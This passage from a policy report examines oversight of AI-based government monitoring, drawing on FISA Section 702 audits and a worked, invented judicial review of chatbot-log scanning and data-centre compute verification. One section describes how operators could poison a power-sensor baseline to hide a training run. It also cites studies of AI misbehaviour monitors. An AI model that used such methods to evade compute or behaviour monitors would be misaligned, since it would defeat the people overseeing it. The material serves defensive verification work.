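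An internal office can also take years to have an effect. In 2020 the Attorney General ordered the FBI to create one, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General notes that reviewers kept finding significant violations that year and in 2021.

An inspector general has more distance from the staff who run the programme. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the FBI's searches in October 2025 and concluded that the widespread violations of earlier years appeared to have stopped. But the review covered only one year, and the inspector general would not say the problems were "entirely in the past", according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). An inspector general's independence also has limits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, though not the Justice Department's, without giving Congress the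 30 days' notice the law requires.

#### The Oversight Board without a quorum

A president can easily weaken an outside auditor, as happened with the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but only one member, Beth Williams, remained after President Trump removed three in January 2025. Two of them, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, but the federal appeals court in Washington put his order on hold that summer. The board still had only one member in April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

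The staff can still publish reports under a policy the board adopted in 2024, and their April 2026 report contains much of what the public knows about the FBI's audits. The report found that the recent reforms had improved privacy and compliance. But it assessed the procedures the court approved in 2025, so readers could not learn from it how serious the newer filters were.

The report also lacked the open disagreement that a full board can provide. When the board reported on Section 702 in 2023, its members split 3–2 over whether a court should approve searches for information about Americans, and the public could read both arguments. In 2026 Williams was the only member, and she published an article urging Congress to renew Section 702, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Her view may be right, and earlier boards also found the programme valuable, but an auditor who publicly advocates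 for a programme will find it harder to persuade its critics that the audit was neutral.

A law on AI monitoring could protect its audit board by letting members serve until their successors take office, allowing removal only for misconduct, and letting staff begin investigations without a quorum. Courts may not uphold limits on removal, so the law should also give a second body, such as an inspector general, the same access to the logs.

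#### Britain, Canada and the legislature

Britain's commissioner both approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. If an inspection finds a serious error and disclosure is in the public interest, the commissioner must tell the person affected. A similar duty to users whom a classifier wrongly flags would be useful.

In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner gives approval and a separate body, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, carries out later reviews, so auditors do not have to criticise their own colleagues' decisions. Parliament created the review body in 2019. The agencies it reviews do not have to follow its recommendations. It can examine national security work in any federal department, which lets it follow data from one department to another. Auditors of AI monitoring will need the same reach, because a body that can inspect only the collecting agency cannot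 follow the data once it leaves that agency.

Legislators have the strongest formal powers but often struggle to get information in time. According to The Intercept (2026), Senator Wyden agreed in April 2026 not to hold out for a shorter extension of Section 702 in return for a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asking the administration to release the March ruling within 15 days. Senator Wyden's office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* reproduces the letter, in which the committee's leaders said they expected the release in order to inform the debate. The administration did not release the ruling.

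Congress also gave certain members the right to attend FISA court proceedings. In a letter to the Attorney General, Grassley and Durbin (2025), senators from opposite parties, objected to the procedures the Justice Department wrote for using that right. PCLOB's staff found that these procedures limit attendance. An AI law should give committees such rights directly and not let the monitored department write the conditions.

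### When software does the monitoring

In AI monitoring, a classifier might scan every conversation and an AI agent might decide what to look up next, so the log has to record what the software did as well as what analysts typed.

The dispute over filters would be harder to resolve if analysts used language models. An analyst could ask a model to summarise 10,000 messages, then ask what one user said about a protest, and so find that user's messages without running an ordinary search. The law should treat any operation that picks out an identifiable person's data as a search, whatever tool the analyst uses.

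One instruction to an AI agent could also start thousands of searches. The FBI has a smaller version of this problem with batch jobs, in which an analyst runs many terms under one written reason. If two phone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the legal standard, the FBI counts all 50 searches as violations. The bureau ran 673 searches in batches in 2024 and 3,486 in 2025. A lawyer must approve every batch. Approval for an agent should name the person responsible and cap the number of searches, and the log should record each search.

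#### Version records

An auditor cannot judge a past decision using a newer version of the classifier. The agency should keep every version it used, with its settings, instructions and dates, so that the auditor can rerun an old decision and get the same result. Even small changes should be recorded, because lowering the score above which a conversation is flagged from 0.9 to 0.8 could sharply increase the number of people affected without changing the approved rules.

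#### Test conversations with known answers

The auditor can add invented conversations to the feed and check which ones the classifier flags. Some should be clearly dangerous and others harmless but alarming, such as questions from a student or a crime novelist. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless ones, its false alarm rate for conversations of that kind is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three. Agency staff should not know which conversations are tests, or they could adjust the classifier to pass them. A few people outside the monitoring team should know, so that they can stop anyone from investigating a user who does not exist.

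#### Conversations the software discarded

An auditor who reads only the conversations the classifier flagged will find its false alarms but not the dangerous conversations it missed. To find those, the auditor has to read conversations the classifier discarded. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, 1,000 of them dangerous, a classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous ones misses 100. An auditor reading discarded conversations at random would have to read about a million to find one of those 100.

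That would also seriously intrude on people who did nothing wrong. A better approach is to read a small anonymised sample of the conversations that scored just below the threshold, or to run a second classifier and read only the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree. The auditor should also check that the agency deleted what the software discarded.

### What should follow a violation

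The FBI mainly penalises individuals. It immediately suspends employees' access to the data if it suspects intentional or reckless misuse, and compliance affects the bonuses and promotions of field office leaders. Such penalties can also discourage proper searches. Officials told PCLOB that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear of punishment may have contributed to the drop in searches, and PCLOB's staff worried that analysts might miss real threats. An agency should therefore punish an analyst who conceals a mistake more severely than one who reports it.

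Punishing individuals would not have fixed the filters, because staff were using tools their agencies had given them. In such a case the reviewer should suspend the tool until the agency fixes it. When the FBI switched off its participants filter in 2025, the rest of the programme continued.

When the reviewer orders an agency to delete unlawfully held data, auditors should use the export records to confirm that every copy is gone. The reviewer may need to keep a sealed copy temporarily, because deletion could destroy evidence an affected person needs for a complaint.

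Refusing to renew the whole programme is the strongest sanction, but reviewers will rarely use it if they think the programme prevents attacks. In March 2026 the FISA court reportedly found serious defects and still approved another year of surveillance. An AI monitoring law should give the reviewer milder sanctions, such as renewing for only three months, excluding a particular tool or capping the number of searches.

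The law should also penalise missed publication deadlines, since officials faced no obvious consequences for missing the one in September. It could bar the reviewer from renewing a programme until the agency has published the last audit's main findings, with a short extension if publication would expose a flaw the agency has not yet fixed.

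## Worked example of a review, from application to audit

Suppose a country has passed an AI monitoring law that makes a judge the reviewer, and the monitoring agency applies for approval of a one-year programme. The programme is invented, along with its figures and outcome, but the named sources are real. The agency asks for:

- **Part (a):** monthly reports from every data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips.
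- **Part (b):** a continuous feed of data from the same sites about what the chips are doing.
- **Part (c):** automated scanning of the usage logs of three developers, with 200 million users between them, for signs that someone is planning an attack with weapons or by hacking.

Part (c) would have supporters. Twenty-one American prosecutors urged AI companies in December 2026 to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, according to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*. But the prosecutors wanted the companies to review the conversations, whereas the invented agency wants to scan the logs itself.

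### Sorting the application

The judge should first split up the application, because a single decision on all of it would make the scanning look as routine as the monthly reports.

| Part | Whose information | Approval it needs |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Monthly reports | Mainly the data centres' operators | A published rule, which operators can contest before any penalty |
| (b) Continuous feed | Operators and their customers | Programme approval for a fixed term, and separate approval to identify a customer |
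| (c) Scanning of logs | Users | Programme approval for the scan, and an individual warrant to identify a user |

**Part (a)** asks for little that cloud providers don't already record for billing. However, Ansari points out that each provider's records cover only its own machines, so they won't show that a customer has split a large job between two providers. The judge should ask:

- If one company owns the chips and another rents them, which one reports them?
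- Would totals be enough, without customers' names?
- What would the agency do differently after reading a report?

**Part (b)** could reveal when a developer starts a training run, how long it lasts and when it fails. The judge should ask:

- What would the feed show that the monthly reports would not?
- Does the agency need a reading every second, or would one a day be enough?
- How many false alarms would a whole data centre produce?
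- Could the operator keep the data and answer questions about it?

**Part (c)** raises the hardest questions:

- What separates planning an attack from curiosity, fiction or security research?
- How many innocent people would the scan flag in a year, and who would read their conversations?
- What would happen to a flagged user before anyone checked the flag?
- What would the agency find that the developers' own scans miss?

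The last question matters because developers already do much of this work. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag conversations, trained staff who read them in context, and deeper investigation of the most serious cases. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

The agency could also request individual users' data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Part (c), by contrast, would examine the conversations of 200 million people.

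### The false alarm arithmetic

According to the application, one user in a million is planning an attack. The classifier detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else.

- One in a million of 200 million users is 200 people planning an attack.
- The classifier flags 90% of them, or 180.
- It also flags 0.01% of the other users, or about 20,000.
- Of the 20,180 flagged users, 180 are planning an attack, which is 0.9%.

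Fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct. The share of attackers is a guess, and the false alarm rate may be wrong too, so the judge should see how much the result depends on each.

| False alarm rate | Users planning an attack | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million | 180 | 200,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 180 | 20,000 | 0.9% |
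| 0.001% | 1 in 1 million | 180 | 2,000 | 8% |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1 million | 180 | 200 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 18 | 20,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 8% |

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if a classifier caught all 200 attackers, only 1% of its flags would be correct at the same false alarm rate.

People who hear "90% detection" easily forget how rare attackers are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of software that predicts misbehaviour by AI models, guards against this by reporting what share of a monitor's flags would be correct if 8% of cases were malicious. At that rate, 99.9% of the invented classifier's flags would be correct. The agency could truthfully quote this figure, but it would be irrelevant to a population with one attacker in a million.

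An overall accuracy score can be just as misleading. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of spotting employees who threaten their own company, two language models both scored 0.80 overall. One had a false alarm rate of 2.1% and referred three people for investigation. The other had a rate of 81.3% and referred 41.

#### Adding a second check

The agency proposes to run a second classifier on the flagged accounts, looking for more specific signs such as a named target or an attempt to buy materials. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 144 attackers and 200 innocent users, so 42% of the remaining flags are correct. The programme would then miss 56 of the 200 attackers, up from 20.

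Odds give a quick way to confirm this figure. Before the scan, the odds that a given user is planning an attack are about 1 to 1,000,000. Each check multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. The first check multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,000, and the second by 0.8 ÷ 0.01, or 80. The resulting odds are 720,000 to 1,000,000, which is the same 42% probability.

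Multiplying like this works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for testing computer security, warns that two checks built on the same family of model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second check simply repeats the first one's mistake in 10% of the false flags, 2,180 innocent users remain flagged and only 6% of the flags are correct. If it repeats half the mistakes, the share of correct flags falls to 1.4%. The judge should therefore ask how the second check performed on flags that the first one raised.

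A human reader is less likely than a second classifier to repeat the first classifier's mistakes, but can still dismiss a real threat. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees looked at the messages, and some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. In February 2026, eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the police identified the user as the suspect.

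OpenAI has since become much more willing to contact the police. It used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. Its legal team argued for more user privacy, and the company said that reporting too readily could cause harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it made more than 200 referrals, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is at least 25 times the old rate, but the company gave no baseline, and the total does not show how many of the threats were real.

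Some referrals lead to convictions. A Florida man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. A judge has to weigh cases like this against the number of innocent people whose conversations someone would read.

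### The same application in three procedures

Suppose the invented application has four flaws. It lets the agency share findings with other departments "as appropriate". It gives its false alarm rate per conversation, not per user. Its second check uses the same model as the first, with a different prompt. Its reporting form would count rented chips twice, once for the owner and once for the renter.

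#### A judge who hears only the agency

The judge would probably notice the sharing clause, because finding vague legal wording is part of the job. She might also ask why the application sets no date for deleting the data. But 0.01% looks small, and nothing in the file suggests a problem with it.

#### A judge with an amicus and a technical expert

The amicus would argue for a narrower purpose and a stricter sharing clause. The expert would ask whether the 0.01% false-positive rate is per user or per conversation. If it is per conversation and the mistakes are independent, a user who has 200 conversations in a year has a chance of 1 − 0.9999<sup>200</sup>, or about 2%, of being falsely flagged at least once. The scan would then flag about 4 million innocent users instead of 20,000.

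At 15 minutes per account, reading 20,000 accounts would take 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three people, and reading 4 million would take a million hours. In practice the mistakes would probably cluster on people such as crime novelists, so the scan would flag fewer users but flag some of them repeatedly.

The expert would also ask to see the test used to estimate the false-alarm rate. Suppose the classifier raised five false alarms in 50,000 harmless conversations. That is 0.01%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.003% to 0.023%. The expert would then find that the second check uses the same model as the first, and ask for a different model.

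#### A hearing with the developers and data centre operators

The companies would spot the double counting immediately, because they would have to fill in the form. They could also tell the judge that two of the three developers already run similar scans, and that many accounts belong to a whole classroom or office, so a flag may not identify one person.

But the companies might offer to accept part (c) if the agency drops part (b), which exposes their training schedules, so the users would still need their own advocate. The companies would also learn what the agency looks for, and an employee might leak it.

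| Procedure | Likely to miss | Estimated time | Who learns the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and agency | The classifier's true error rate, and practical problems at the companies | 30 days | The court's cleared staff |
| Judge, amicus and expert | Facts that only the companies know | 60 days | A few more cleared people |
| Hearing with the companies | Users' interests, without an advocate; flaws in tests the companies can't see | 90 days | Lawyers and engineers at several companies |

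The first two estimates are based on the US surveillance court's usual timetable for yearly programmes and its 2025 review with amici, and the third is a guess. None of these delays matters much for a programme that will run for a year, so the judge should combine the procedures. She can hear the companies on parts (a) and (b) and on how their logs work, then examine the secret details of the classifier with only the agency, the amicus, the expert and the users' advocate present.

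### Agreed questions instead of a continuous feed

The agency wants part (b) in order to learn whether someone is secretly training a very large model. It can find this out without a running record of every job. The operator could keep the data, and the agency could receive only the answers to a list of questions that the judge has approved:

- Did any customer use more than 10 million chip-hours last month? (This is about 14,000 chips running continuously.)
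- Did chips that the operator had set aside for answering users' requests do any training?
- How many chip-hours did the site use that no declared job accounts for?

Every answer would be yes, no or a number. If the third answer is small enough, too little unexplained computing remains for a forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach but warns that proving so little remains is hard with most ways of classifying work.

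#### A trusted intermediary

The simplest way to get the answers is to have an independent body work them out from the operator's records. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify AI developers. A similar body could answer the agency's questions. But developers opt into Ball's system and the bodies compete for their business, so a lenient body might attract more of it. Ball includes safeguards against competition lowering standards, but for monitoring it would be safer if the judge assigned an intermediary to each operator.

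#### Hardware that reports only answers

Hardware could reduce the need to trust people. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would combine detailed records of a chip's work into a summary containing only what the verifier needs. This requires software that can turn the details into an answer automatically. If the software can't do that, the paper suggests, as a fallback, letting a representative read the records in a controlled room, under the operator's supervision, and take away only what they remember.

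*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another design, which records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It transmits only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. A separate secure cluster can later check the original data against the hashes without showing it to the verifier. The method makes it harder to send the results of secret work out of the data centre, but does not directly prevent the work.

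In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an electrical sensor on one AI chip. He recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work, then trained software to flag anything different. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An agency could reduce them by acting only when many chips raise the alarm together, since a large training run uses thousands. This test doesn't show how well that would work. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

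Operators could also sabotage the sensor's baseline. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, and the software then completely missed one kind of disguised training. It still flagged ordinary training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. An inspector should therefore supervise the baseline recording and also test the sensor with disguised training. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector.

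#### Limits of this approach

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that states could eventually verify large-scale computing while protecting secrets. But it predicts that operators will be able to evade the hardware methods until much more research has been done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would be ready sooner, though their effectiveness is unclear. In the invented programme, the judge should give data centre staff a protected way to report false answers.

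A false alarm also puts an honest company in a difficult position. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a developer may not want to clear itself by revealing its real work. The intermediary could examine the work in confidence and tell the agency only whether the alarm was false.

Even the answers to simple questions can reveal secrets when combined. If the agency asks for a site's total chip-hours, then for the total without one customer, it can subtract to find that customer's use. The judge should approve the whole list of questions together and limit how often the agency can ask them. The list won't cover dangers that nobody thought to ask about, so the agency should be able to apply to add questions.

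### The judge's order

The judge approves part (a) for one year, after the agency fixes the double counting. She replaces part (b) with a six-month arrangement in which an intermediary answers agreed questions. She refuses a scan of all 200 million users but permits a 90-day trial on a random tenth of them, or 20 million. Before the trial, the agency must replace its second check with a different model and bring false alarms down to 0.01% of users over the 90 days.

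Her conditions are:

1. **Purpose.** The agency may use the information only to find undeclared large training runs and people planning attacks that could kill someone or shut down an essential service. It may not use it for immigration, tax or unrelated criminal cases.
2. **Data fields.** Operators will report the number and type of their chips, total chip-hours and power use. Under part (b), the agency will receive only answers to the approved questions. Under part (c), developers will run the classifiers on their own servers. For each account that both classifiers flag, they will give the human reviewers a random code and the relevant passages, with names and contact details removed.
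3. **Human review.** Two trained people, at least one from outside the agency, must read the passages and agree that they show planning. The agency must then obtain a warrant from this court before the developer reveals who the user is. If someone could die before the court can act, the developer may identify the user immediately, and the agency must apply for the warrant within three working days.
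4. **Retention.** The agency must delete passages within seven days if the human reviewers dismiss them, and within 30 days if it has not applied for a warrant. It must delete operators' reports and answers after one year. The auditor may keep a sealed, anonymised sample until the audit ends.
5. **Sharing.** The agency may share a user's information only with people who can stop the suspected attack, and must record what it sends them. It needs the court's permission to share anything with a foreign government. Recipients must delete the information if the court orders it.
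6. **Logging.** The agency and the developers must record every search, disclosure, deletion and change to the classifiers. They must send each record immediately to a server that the court controls.
7. **Expiry.** Each part ends on its stated date, even if the agency has applied to renew it. The scan stops earlier if the first classifier flags more than 4,000 accounts, twice the number the agency predicts.
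8. **Report-back.** Every month the agency must report the number of flags, dismissals, warrants and known mistakes to the court. It must report a serious mistake within two working days. It must publish the totals when the trial ends.

If the agency's estimates are right, the trial should flag about 18 attackers and 2,000 innocent users. The limit of 4,000 flags lets the judge act if the total is much higher, which would mean that the estimates were wrong or that someone had changed the classifier.

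### What the audit finds

In the eighth week the scan reaches 4,000 flags and stops. The auditors rerun some of the flagged conversations through earlier versions of the first classifier and find that an engineer lowered its threshold in week five. He wanted to catch more attackers and didn't realise the change needed approval. Most of the extra flags concern students on a computer security course.

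By then the agency has applied for 11 warrants and the judge has granted four. One led to an arrest, and the other three users turned out to be harmless. The agency presents the arrest as proof that the scan works. The arrest shows that the scan can find a real attacker, but nobody can tell how many it missed, because nobody knows how many of the 20 million users were planning an attack.

Before the threshold changed, the auditors planted 100 invented conversations about planning attacks to estimate the classifier's detection rate. The classifier caught 71, so its true detection rate for conversations like these is probably between 61% and 80%, below the 90% stated in the application.

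The auditors also visit a data centre and find 600 chips that are missing from its monthly reports. The operator had left out a room of older machines, and it corrects the reports.

The judge could reasonably end the scan at this point, but she allows one more 90-day trial on the same number of accounts, with the original threshold, and requires the agency to compare its results with the developers' own scans. If the developers would have found the same people, she will not renew part (c).

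### Checklist of warning signs

| Warning sign | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|
| One application combines routine reports with intrusive searches | Decide each part separately |
| The agency can't say what it would do with the data | Refuse that part |
| The application gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate | Ask how many innocent people it would flag in a year |
| An error rate doesn't specify users, conversations or days | Ask for the number of affected people |
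| The test data contained far more attackers than the real population | Redo the arithmetic with a realistic share |
| The second check uses the same model as the first | Ask for a different model or a human reader |
| The application uses phrases such as "relevant data" or "as appropriate" | Require a list of data fields and recipients |
| Nobody outside the agency has repeated the main test | Have an independent expert repeat it |
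| A company agreed while it was seeking a contract or licence | Ask the company in private why it agreed |
| The agency calls the matter urgent but prepared it for months | Preserve the data and hold a full hearing |
| The number of flags differs greatly from the forecast | Pause the scan and check for changes |
| The agency's records don't match the developer's | Find the missing entries before renewing |
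| A new tool or classifier version appears without notice | Suspend it and examine its past use |
| The agency reports successes but no mistakes | Test the system with known cases |
| A renewal application repeats last year's text | Question the staff who run the system |
| The agency misses a publication deadline | Delay renewal until it publishes |
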